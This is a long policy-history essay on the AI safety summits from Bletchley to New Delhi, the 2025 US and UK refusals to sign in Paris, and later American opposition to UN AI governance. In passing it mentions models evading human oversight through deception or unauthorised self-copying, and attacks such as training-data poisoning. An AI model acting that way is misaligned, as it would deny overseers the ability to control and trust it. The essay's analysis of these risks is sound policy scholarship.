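# The 2025 retreat from multilateral AI safety commitments as a test of coordination skepticism

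## What states promised in 2023 and 2024, and why some doubted it would hold

International coordination on AI safety means governments agreeing on how to handle AI dangers that cross borders. It mostly concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Between November 2023 and November 2024, governments held two summits on the subject and founded the first AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. They also joined those institutes in an international network. In February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration of the third summit, in Paris, and by June both had renamed their institutes.

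Some observers had expected a retreat like the one in 2025. Coordination skepticism is the view that binding international agreement on advanced AI is too unlikely to be worth pursuing first, and people who held it could cite the retreat as proof. How strongly the retreat supports their view depends on what states had promised and what the skeptics had predicted beforehand.

### Bletchley, November 2023

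The idea of a summit came partly from AI companies. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy, recount that the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI met Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in May 2023, discussed the risk that AI might pose to human survival, and argued that Britain could lead an international meeting on governing it. Sunak announced the summit in June. Hawks in his Conservative Party opposed inviting China, while his own team thought an agreement without Beijing would mean far less. A Chinese delegation eventually came to the summit at Bletchley Park and endorsed the result.

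Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). New Zealand joined in October 2024. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm," deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable models. They worried that people might misuse these models and that developers might fail to keep them in line with human intent. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Ritchie and colleagues count this as the first time that all the leading AI nations signed a joint commitment on global AI risk.

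The declaration's commitments were much weaker than its description of the risks. The signatories resolved to cooperate, to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, to develop risk-based policies at home, and to meet again in 2024. They also recognised that their approaches might differ with national circumstances and law. The declaration sets no limits on models and provides for no inspections or penalties, so a government could sign it without changing anything.

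*Safety Testing* (2023), the UK government's chair's statement from the second day, records a further agreement among a smaller group. Ten countries and the European Union agreed with leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, to collaborate on testing the next generation of models for risks to national security and public safety, both before and after release. The governments planned to share results with other countries where they could do so safely. China had agreed to the summit's shared language but was not in this group, so it had no part in the testing plan from the start.

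The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that multiple participants thought voluntary commitments would need a legal footing in due course. It also records a suggestion that governments should presume some models dangerous and require proof of their safety before release. The participants left these ideas to later summits, but they agreed on a scientific report on frontier AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

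### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea hosted the second summit six months later, with Britain as co-chair. On 21 May the leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). The declaration omits the earlier warning of catastrophe. It refers to a "broad range of risks" and treats safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals.

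China did not sign the Seoul Declaration. The declaration's eleven parties were the same eleven that had agreed on the testing plan at Bletchley, a group that had never included China, so China's absence is little evidence of an early departure. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), issued the next day, is better evidence of a gap. It was signed by 27 countries and the European Union, nearly the whole Bletchley list, but Brazil, Ireland and China were missing, while Mexico and New Zealand had joined. Ritchie and colleagues add that China did not rule out taking part in future, and it later signed in Paris.

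The ministers were also more specific about danger than the leaders. They described models that could help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would become severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. This was the closest any of the summit texts came to discussing limits, but the ministers agreed only to work on proposals.

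The firmest promises in Seoul came from companies. Sixteen of them accepted the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), preserved in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents. The signatories included the American developers and, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* noted, firms from China and the United Arab Emirates. The Chinese firm, Zhipu AI, signed even though China did not sign the summit's government texts. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, setting thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable and explaining what it would do if a model came near them. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

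The companies had promised to stop, which no government had done. But each company set its own thresholds, taking advice from its home government "as appropriate", and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them. The companies could also change their approach if they explained the change in public. The commitments were explicitly voluntary, and TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* reported doubts at the time about whether voluntary measures were tough enough. Many of the companies did meet the commitment to publish frameworks by the time of the Paris meeting, *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, found.

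### The institutes and their network

The declarations would have had little lasting effect without staff to carry them out. Britain had set aside £100 million in early 2023 for a taskforce on large AI models, and at Bletchley Sunak's government turned it into the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), the first such body in the world. Its first milestone was to have a testing process ready for the models due in 2024. The United States launched its own institute at the same summit. Japan, Singapore and the European Union's AI Office followed in early 2024, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), and Canada and South Korea announced plans for institutes. In April 2024 the United States and Britain signed a memorandum on close cooperation between their institutes.

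The institutes relied on developers to let them test models voluntarily, and by most accounts the arrangement worked. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that UK AISI moved as quickly as a start-up once his company gave it access. Ritchie and colleagues quote his remark as a sign of the institute's standing among developers. Elizabeth Kelly, who directed the American institute, told CSIS that all the leading developers had committed to work with it on tests. But the American institute had no statute of its own, and technology companies wrote to Congress in July and October 2024 asking for one. A new administration can more easily rename or redirect an institute without a statute, which matters for interpreting the events of 2025.

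The network grew out of the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), an annex to the Seoul Declaration. Its signatories said they intended to draw on common scientific assessments and to try to make their technical methods more compatible. They listed steps that "may" follow, including exchanging evaluations and data, sharing information about models, and monitoring safety incidents.

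The network began with ten members: the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia. Germany and Italy had signed the statement of intent but did not join at this stage, and China was not a member. The members first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, about two weeks after the American presidential election. For the meeting, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced a joint mission statement, the findings of a first multilateral testing exercise, a joint statement on how to assess the risks of advanced systems, and more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content. Shortly before the meeting, CSIS had pointed out that the founding statement defined no specific goals or mechanisms for the institutes' collaboration. Because the network was only months old and its purposes were still open, its later course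 is weak evidence about whether states can coordinate.

### Four grades of coordination

All this was called coordination, though signing a declaration demands far less of a state than letting foreigners inspect its data centres. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) reviews schemes that divide such arrangements into soft and hard law, and others that classify them by function, from building scientific consensus to enforcing restrictions and responding to emergencies. A four-grade scale is enough for the events of 2025 and 2026. The last grade involves verification, the means by which one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it.

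| Grade | What states do | The summit record by the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared language | Sign a common description of the risks and the aims | Bletchley, with China; Seoul, without China |
| Shared science and testing | Pool research, align methods, test models together | A network of ten members with one joint exercise behind it; Bengio's scientific report |
| Incident communication | Warn one another when a system causes serious harm or nearly does | A possible future step in the Seoul statement of intent |
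| Binding limits with verification | Accept legal limits on frontier AI and let others check compliance | None |

The grades are ordered by how much freedom a state gives up, but states don't have to adopt them in that order. Two rivals could agree to warn each other of accidents without ever having tested a model together, and a government that refuses to sign a declaration may still let its scientists work with foreign colleagues.

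Binding law on AI existed elsewhere by the end of 2024. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August, with a category for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, at first defined by the amount of computation used in training. The Council of Europe had drafted a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which states outside Europe could also join. But the Act covers the European market and the convention deals with rights, and neither gave the United States or China a way to check what the other was building.

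### Coordination skepticism before 2025

Doubts about such agreements predate the summits. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022), who wrote for the research project AI Impacts, described two responses to the fear that someone will build a machine able to seize control of the world. One is to build a safer machine first, and the other is to try to prevent anyone from building such machines, at least while nobody knows how dangerous they are. She thought the second obviously worth considering, but found that many of her colleagues did not. In notes on the essay, Matuschak summarizes the attitude Grace opposed, saying that people in the field had come to treat slowing AI as impossible, useless or not even worth trying.

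The reasoning behind the attitude appears in an essay that TIME published in 2023, again in order to question it. If a careful laboratory pauses, a more reckless one takes the lead, perhaps one in China, and the world ends up in worse hands than if the careful laboratory had pressed on. The argument treats AI as a classic arms race. Both texts give the skeptical view as an opponent would give it, which is a reason for some caution about the wording, though hardly about whether people held it. Grace was still arguing against the same common wisdom in April 2026, in *An easy coordination problem?*

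Skeptics had evidence even while the summits were going well. In October 2022 the Biden administration had restricted China's access to the most advanced chips, building on controls from Donald Trump's first term. Ritchie and colleagues describe the policy as having rare bipartisan support. China announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, just before Bletchley. At the United Nations, Natorski recounts, the United States and China each promoted a resolution on AI and then led its own group of friendly states. Both resolutions passed without a vote, so the rivalry did not stop either side from accepting the other's general language.

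As a forecast, the race argument covers only what developers and states will do when restraint would mean giving up a lead. Someone who accepted it in 2023 had reason to expect no binding limits with verification, and no matching restraint from rivals if one side slowed down. The argument gave no date and no reason to expect that Washington and London would be the ones to step back. The usual example of the unreliable party was China, which signed in Paris. The argument also gave little reason to expect trouble over shared language, since a nonbinding declaration barely constrains a racing state. A consistent skeptic could well have bet that everyone would go on signing. It may be right that a government unwilling to sign even a nonbinding declaration will never accept inspectors, but this is an inference from the refusals and should not be credited as a prediction.

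Another common doubt in 2023 and 2024 is easy to confuse with skepticism. The participants at Bletchley who wanted a legal footing for voluntary commitments thought binding rules were necessary and within reach. Peter Kyle, then the opposition's technology spokesman in Britain, responded to the Bletchley Declaration by demanding binding requirements on the companies that build powerful AI. The British government itself forecast in February 2024, in a passage that Ritchie and colleagues quote, that all jurisdictions would eventually want mandatory rules for the most capable general-purpose systems. This forecast, also made before the 2025 retreat, was the opposite of the skeptics' prediction, and like theirs it gave no date.

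Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed the Paris statement in February 2025, but the United States and Britain did not. There have since been three competing readings of that retreat. The structural reading is that it came from lasting causes that any government would face, such as rivalry and the difficulty of checking compliance. The political-cycle reading is that it came from particular governments and political moods, and can reverse when they change. The wrong-measure reading is that summit declarations are poor evidence either way about the coordination that matters.

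## The Paris summit and the two refusals to sign

France hosted the third summit in the series at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. France named it the AI Action Summit, whereas Britain had called its own an AI Safety Summit. CSIS explained that the French used "action" to mean the adoption of AI. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came to Paris, while Britain had capped its meeting at 100 people representing 30 countries. The French summit also had about a hundred side events over roughly ten days. CSIS thought the larger attendance made consensus much harder to reach, though it helped France attract investors.

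### On stage and off it

President Emmanuel Macron announced more than €109 billion of investment in French AI. Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, presented a European total of €200 billion, of which more than 60 companies and investors had pledged €150 billion and a new Commission initiative was to add the rest. Macron promoted France's nuclear power stations as a source of electricity for data centres, answering Donald Trump's oil slogan, "drill, baby, drill", with "plug, baby, plug". He also wanted less red tape, but he told the closing session that people would reject AI as unreliable without rules that gave them a reason to trust it (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*).

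The International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley under Yoshua Bengio, came out about a week before the Paris summit with more than a hundred contributors. According to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, the organisers relegated it to a side event while company executives had the most prominent roles, and the summit's chief, Anne Bouverot, dismissed threats to human survival as "science fiction". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, gives a matching account in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, and adds that delegates heard this dismissal of the risks from the opening address onwards.

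Many of the safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul existed by February, but CSIS found that none of the companies presented one at the Paris summit. They talked about innovation and new products instead. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that people who wanted to discuss the frameworks hastily arranged presentations in hotels around the city. He says the summits were originally meant, in part, to give companies a venue to present and improve such documents, but the Paris hosts didn't provide one. The ministers in Seoul had also hoped to have proposals on risk thresholds ready by then, but the final statement contains none.

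### The Paris statement

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) sets out priorities such as narrowing the digital divide between rich and poor countries, avoiding concentrated markets, protecting workers and making AI environmentally sustainable. Its signatories promised relatively little action. Nine governments, including those of France, India, Germany and Kenya, had founded a platform for public-interest AI projects. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and supported a network of observatories on jobs. They also reaffirmed plans for a global dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel on AI, which the United Nations General Assembly had already endorsed in the Global Digital Compact.

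The Paris statement mostly mentions safety in lists. It says AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy", as well as open, inclusive, transparent and ethical. It calls on governments to reflect together on safety, along with gender equality, linguistic diversity and intellectual property. In one short paragraph on "Trust and Safety", the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, "note" the voluntary commitments launched there, and say what they will keep working on. The difference from Bletchley is clearest in a side-by-side comparison of the wording on risk.

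| Subject | Bletchley, November 2023 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Nothing |
| Misuse | Substantial risks, with special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology | Nothing |
| Control | Models may depart from what humans intend | Nothing |
| State of knowledge | Capabilities "not fully understood" and so hard to predict | Nothing specific to frontier AI |
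| False information | Frontier AI may amplify disinformation | "risks of AI to information integrity" |

The UK government's Bletchley text mentions disinformation at the end of a sentence about graver dangers. It is the only specific danger from that sentence that the Paris signatories kept. A government could therefore sign in Paris without accepting that the most capable models pose any severe risk, and one that took those risks very seriously could find nothing in the text to support. A footnote limits the Paris statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits", so the organisers did not intend it to cover military systems.

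The speeches in the Grand Palais had no effect on the statement's wording. EU governments had endorsed it unanimously on the evening of 6 February, after extending the procedure twice, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). Transformer had leaked a draft the week before the summit and found the final version identical to it. So the governments that refused to sign had time to study the text, and they got none of the changes they may have wanted after the leak.

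### Who signed

Most accounts give a total of 61 signatories, which CSIS describes as countries and regional blocs. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 60, made up of 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission. MLex's *Global 'sustainable, inclusive AI' declaration signed by China* (2025) gave the same figures on the day. The totals may differ because early lists were untidy. The one that the Élysée, the French president's office, released on 11 February names Estonia twice, omits Cambodia, and includes organisations such as UNESCO and the AI company Hugging Face.

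About 100 countries took part, by MLex's count, so roughly forty did not sign. Most coverage focused on the United States and Britain, but Ó hÉigeartaigh notes that several other countries from the Bletchley process also refused. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey signed at Bletchley but are missing from the Paris list. A missing name is weaker evidence than a stated refusal, since a government may not have sent anyone with authority to sign.

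Hallam reported that China signed, to the surprise of some observers. Chinese experts had also come to Paris to argue for cooperation on AI risks. Signing required very little of Beijing, because nothing in the statement limits Chinese models or lets foreigners examine them. The signature is therefore poor evidence of what China would accept in a stronger agreement.

### The American refusal

The United States gave no immediate reason for not signing the declaration, Reuters reported in teiss' *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*. The nearest thing to an official explanation is Vice President JD Vance's speech on the summit's second day, during his first foreign trip in office. Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025) has the transcript.

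Vance told the audience that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety", which he recalled as the title of an earlier summit. He said that American AI would remain the world's gold standard and that the United States would be the partner of choice for other countries. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and said that AI had to stay free of ideological bias and of censorship by authoritarian governments. He also said that the administration would make sure AI created jobs for American workers.

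Vance's best-known sentence came later in the speech: "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). He said it would be won by building, from power plants to chip factories. But he also told the audience that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window". *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), an approving opinion piece, includes this qualification, which many summaries of the speech omit.

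Most of Vance's specific complaints were about the European Union. He said its Digital Services Act forced American firms to police "so-called misinformation", and its data protection law, the GDPR, burdened small companies with legal costs. The administration was troubled by reports that foreign governments were considering "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and he warned that America "cannot and will not accept that". He also warned against cheap technology from authoritarian states. Partnering with such states, he said in a passage that Hallam quotes, "means chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He did not name China, but almost all listeners must have understood that he meant it.

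Vance asked for international regulatory regimes that would foster AI instead of strangling it. He said the United States did not want or need to go it alone and wished "to partner with all of you". In February, Washington was offering cooperation on American terms, with safety a low priority. It rejected global governance in general only later in the year.

All the evidence on why the United States did not sign this text is second-hand. CSIS reported that the Americans disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. An unnamed official told the Financial Times something similar, and The Wire relayed that the wording on international governance was part of the problem. In the most detailed report, which Ó hÉigeartaigh summarises for RUSI, the Times of London said Washington had stipulated that the statement should not mention existential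 risk (the possibility that AI destroys humanity or its future), AI's environmental effects or the United Nations.

The final text repeatedly refers to the environment and the United Nations but never mentions existential risk. If the Times was right about the American demands, the text met only the one about extreme danger, and the Americans still refused to sign. The French may well have left the subject out for their own reasons, given what Bouverot thought of it. Either way, the statement had almost no safety provisions for the Americans to reject, so Vance's speech is much better evidence of the administration's attitude to the safety agenda than its refusal to sign.

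### The British refusal

Britain never signed, and it seems to have decided late. On the first day of the summit, four days after the EU governments had endorsed the text, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle told Politico that Britain "was in negotiations", according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*. On the second day, a spokesman for Prime Minister Keir Starmer told Reuters that discussions were continuing and that Britain was joining other initiatives, according to teiss.

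Downing Street gave several reasons on 11 February for not signing the declaration. A spokesman told the BBC that Britain "hadn't been able to agree all parts" of it and would only ever sign what was in its national interest, as reported in The Star's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* (2025). Another reason, reported in LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025), was that the text "did not reflect the UK's policy positions on opportunity and security". The same spokesman denied that Britain was following Washington, saying "This isn't about the US." The most specific reason was that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not do enough on "harder questions around national security". According to The Standard, a government spokesperson told reporters that Britain still agreed with "much" of the declaration.

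Britain's complaint about security fits the text. The Paris statement mentions neither cyberattacks nor biological weapons, though Bletchley's signatories had singled out both fields. The footnote on civil uses does not resolve the complaint, because criminals who misuse a commercial model raise a question of national security even when no army is involved. The complaint about governance is less clear. Britain may have been objecting that the signatories endorsed a dialogue and a panel at the United Nations without explaining what either would do, but it did not say so.

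Ministers answered three questions from members of the House of Lords about the declaration without identifying a sentence that Britain could not accept. On 12 February, one member asked whether the government intended to propose amendments. Lord Vallance, a minister in the technology department, replied two weeks later. He repeated the objections about governance and national security and proposed no amendments, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows, but said Britain remained "an active and eager participant in all future AI Summits". In late April, Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat, asked which words the government would have wanted removed. Vallance offered to write to her with "the precise details", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025). In July another minister, Baroness Twycross (2025), answered a similar question from Lord Effingham by letter, repeating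 the same two objections.

Some observers therefore suspected another motive. In Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*, Jeni Tennison, who runs the non-profit Connected by Data, said it was unclear whether the government objected to any part of the statement or was "simply trying to stay on the good side of Trump and US investors". *UK just 'didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says* (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025) also reported speculation that Britain had sided with the United States. The timing and Britain's earlier willingness to sign non-binding texts make the suspicion reasonable. A month earlier, Starmer had promised to be "pro-growth and pro-innovation on regulation", which was close to Vance's message. But nobody has produced direct evidence of American pressure, and the official reasons stayed the same for five months.

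Britain's signature on other agreements also suggests that it wasn't simply imitating the United States. Twycross pointed to agreements on cybersecurity and sustainability. The cybersecurity agreement was *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), a risk analysis by France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI. Agencies from 18 other countries co-signed it, including Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, but no American agency did. The document describes how an attacker can corrupt a model's training data, extract confidential information from it, or alter its inputs to make it misbehave. It advises users to keep humans in charge of critical actions and to map their suppliers, and it recommends that cybersecurity agencies and AI safety institutes share information about new threats. It covers attacks on AI systems but not attacks that people carry out with AI, so it addresses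 only part of Britain's complaint about security.

Britain also supported the Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI. The French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) lists Britain among ten supporting governments, along with France, Germany, Kenya and South Korea. The coalition had 91 partners, including Nvidia and IBM, but the United States government is not on the list. The two governments that refused to sign therefore acted differently on the same day on AI's environmental effects, a subject Washington reportedly wanted left out of the Paris statement.

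### First verdicts

People who worried about extreme risks harshly criticized the summit, some of them before it opened. When Transformer leaked the draft statement, the computer scientist Stuart Russell called its omission of catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" and urged faster action because the technology was moving so quickly. Gaia Marcus, who directs the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Computer Weekly that the statement failed to build on earlier safety commitments and gave governments no tools for holding companies to account. She saw some promise in the coalition on sustainability and the new foundation for public-interest AI.

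The Future of Life Institute, a prominent group that campaigns for international rules to limit the dangers of advanced AI, urged countries not to sign the declaration, which it considered vague and unambitious, CSIS reported. The United States and Britain then refused to sign.

Others were delighted, mostly with Vance. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, praised him for rejecting European-style precaution. Hodges, in the conservative Daily Signal, understood him to be telling Europe to give up a "regressive overemphasis on AI safety". These writers welcomed the speech as a blow against regulation but said less about whether governments should test dangerous models together.

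Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, made a more careful case in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025). He argued that the summit's lasting result was the chance to marginalise existential risk for good, and that the press had overrated the supposed victory of innovation over regulation. In his account, "AI safety" was a compromise from the start. Politicians were embarrassed to endorse fears of human extinction but afraid to dismiss them, and the vague term let them satisfy the people who held those fears while they worked on more ordinary dangers. He considered extinction scenarios speculative and a distraction from real risks, including cyberattacks, disinformation and help for amateurs who want chemical or biological weapons.

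MacCarthy still wanted the safety institutes to continue, under whatever name, and to keep companies working on foreseeable harms. He praised the joint tests that the American and British institutes had run on models from OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2024. He regretted that the two governments had not signed, because he thought they could have made the removal of speculative risks from the international agenda permanent by doing so.

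MacCarthy and the Future of Life Institute both found that the statement left out the most extreme dangers. For that reason, the institute wanted governments to refuse it and MacCarthy wanted them to sign. The statement was about inclusion, sustainability and governance, with one weak paragraph on safety, so a government could refuse it and still want to cooperate on dangerous models. Yet Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) called it a safety declaration in its headline, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* presented it as building on Bletchley and Seoul. Readers who relied on such descriptions could easily conclude that the US and UK had turned down an agreement on AI safety.

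Mike Bracken, a founding partner of the consultancy Public Digital, told Computer Weekly that the money and institutions to come out of the summit were far more important than its joint statement. Some European officials were losing patience with the summit format. They told CSIS they were considering asking to end the summits and concentrate on existing forums, including the planned scientific panel at the United Nations.

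Ó hÉigeartaigh admitted that he had underestimated how fast political priorities were changing. He proposed handling the security risks of the most advanced models through separate channels, with a small group of states and close links to technical experts, rather than returning the next summit, in India, to Bletchley's agenda. He expected Washington to accept this more readily than broad regulation. He also thought the American and British institutes had the strongest technical expertise on the main security problems, and they were still working together when he wrote, after the Paris summit.

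## How the United States came to reject global governance of AI

In Paris, JD Vance asked other governments for international rules that fostered AI rather than strangling it. Seven months later, the White House told the UN Security Council that it rejected global governance of AI altogether, and President Trump was still saying much the same in November 2026. The American position hardened most at the United Nations, but elsewhere officials kept signing some texts and offering cooperation on their own terms.

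### The Action Plan of July 2025

In July 2025, the Trump administration published its AI strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*, which describes a race for "global dominance" in AI. The last of its three parts deals with the rest of the world. The administration wanted to turn the American lead in data centres, chips and models into an "enduring global alliance" while stopping adversaries from "free-riding" on it. The seven headings of this part include exporting American AI to allies, tightening controls on chip sales, and putting the government at the forefront of evaluating the national security risks of frontier models. Only one heading, "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies," is about international organisations.

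According to the law firm Steptoe, the White House complained in the plan that such organisations "have advocated for burdensome regulations" and for vague codes of conduct that promote cultural agendas at odds with American values. Steptoe also reports that the White House called for robust American participation because it feared China would fill the gap if the United States left. In July 2025, official policy was to take part in these bodies and argue against what they were doing.

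### Consensus in August, a lone campaign by February

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created two bodies for AI on 26 August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who will assess the technology's risks, opportunities and effects. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting where governments discuss policy. The Paris signatories had backed both bodies in advance.

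The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel*, 2025). Spain and Costa Rica had led the negotiations. The United Nations' official meeting summary, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, records no American objection to the AI text. That same morning, the American delegation forced a vote on a routine resolution about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and lost 114 to 1, with 19 abstentions. It could have demanded a vote on the AI resolution too, but did not.

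The tone changed a month later, on 24 September, when South Korea's president chaired a Security Council debate on AI. The United Nations' *Open debate of the Security Council* is a machine transcript of the debate. Secretary-General António Guterres asked for "coherent global regulatory frameworks." Yoshua Bengio, who briefed the Council, said that countries might not trust each other, so any agreements between them would have to be verifiable.

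Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Council that the United States totally rejected any attempt by international bodies to impose "centralized control and global governance of AI", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He said that a flourishing future would come from the freedom of citizens, the "prudence and cooperation of statesmen" and the independence of nations, not from bureaucratic management. He acknowledged that improper use of AI could weaken deterrence and help governments control their people. But he listed "so-called existential risk" with social equity and "climate catastrophism" as ideological fixations that hindered progress. He ended by offering to help allies build their own AI systems on American technology.

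Most of the other speakers in the debate wanted more international governance. China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, said that the UN should play the central role, welcomed the panel and the dialogue, and mentioned China's own proposal for a global AI cooperation organisation. Panama's foreign minister asked for an international regulatory framework. David Lammy, Britain's Deputy Prime Minister, told the Council that superintelligence was "on the horizon" and urged members to act together at the UN. Britain and the United States had both refused to sign the Paris statement, but they already differed on international governance. Russia came closest to the American position on the venue, as its delegate doubted that AI in general fell within the Security Council's mandate.

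The General Assembly held a first session of the Global Dialogue the next day. Axios (2025) concluded that if AI causes disasters, the United States may be outside any global agreement on how to deal with them.

That autumn the United States voted against a resolution on military AI in the Assembly's disarmament committee. Its *Explanation of vote* uses stronger language than Kratsios had. American diplomats wrote that trying to settle the future of AI at the UN would be "a gross violation of national sovereignty". They also warned that the resolution "risks starting down" a path towards central control over the technology and American soldiers. In the same document they welcomed talks with other nations on military AI "outside the UN" and joined the consensus on a resolution about cybersecurity.

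When the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, the United States this time asked for a recorded vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the US delegate registered a "strong objection" to the panel as constituted and called both the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. The Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* also quotes her as saying that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate".

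The Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. About seventy of the 193 member states cast no vote at all, so the result is stronger evidence of American isolation than of enthusiasm among other countries. Ukraine's delegate supported the panel but objected to one member, a Russian nominee whom he linked to a state-owned bank, so the country's abstention had little to do with the American argument.

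Other governments were by then arguing about how the panel should work. The British delegate asked the panel's members to agree on how they would weigh evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the procedure. China wanted the panel to prioritize building capacity in poorer countries. Spain offered to host the first meeting in person. The members' term runs until 11 February 2029, about three weeks after the next American president takes office. The first panel will therefore do nearly all its work under an administration that voted against it.

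### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the fourth summit in the series, the AI Impact Summit, in the same month as the UN vote. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) shortened his earlier statement to "We totally reject global governance of AI." He welcomed the summits' move from "safety" to "action" and then "impact", but suspected that the change was mostly cosmetic. He said too many forums kept up "a general atmosphere of fear", and named the UN's Global Dialogue as an example. He argued that governance had to be local because it had to serve the needs of particular people. He warned governments against joining international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination".

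The United States then endorsed the summit's declaration, which Fortune (2026) described as nonbinding. The Week (2026) reported that the official release lists the United States, Britain, China, Russia and France among 88 endorsing countries and international organisations. Vikaspedia, an Indian reference site, gives a later total of 91. The declaration came out late on a Saturday, a day after most people had expected it.

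Safety is one of the New Delhi declaration's seven themes, under the title "secure and trusted AI." The others include wider access to AI resources, economic growth, science and skills. Safety had roughly the same weight in Paris. CADE's article *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes the declaration's principles as voluntary.

Washington may have accepted this text after refusing the one in Paris partly because of its emphasis. Vikaspedia lists respect for national sovereignty among the declaration's principles, and a text about spreading AI suited an administration that had come to promote American exports. The endorsement is still hard to square with Kratsios's warning about symbolic efforts. It also makes signatures a poor guide to American policy. Judged by signatures alone, the United States returned to multilateral cooperation between February 2025 and February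 2026, but in February 2026 it was also almost alone in opposing the UN panel.

### The G20 and APEC

The United States held the 2026 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, which gave it a good deal of control over the agenda. It cut the G20's many working groups to four, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. It put AI in the innovation group and emphasized deployment instead of safety guardrails. Two delegates said American negotiators had also pressed to remove language on poverty, energy transition and gender from the draft declaration (Patrick, 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*).

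On 1 September a White House official said that the United States would urge G20 members not to establish new bodies to oversee AI, according to a Reuters report cited in Stan (2026), *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*. The occasion was a two-day meeting in North Carolina hosted by Kratsios and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The heads of OpenAI and Nvidia attended in person, and Elon Musk by video. Canada had signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety. Stan points out that the United States opposed creating any institution that could write rules, rather than proposing rules it preferred.

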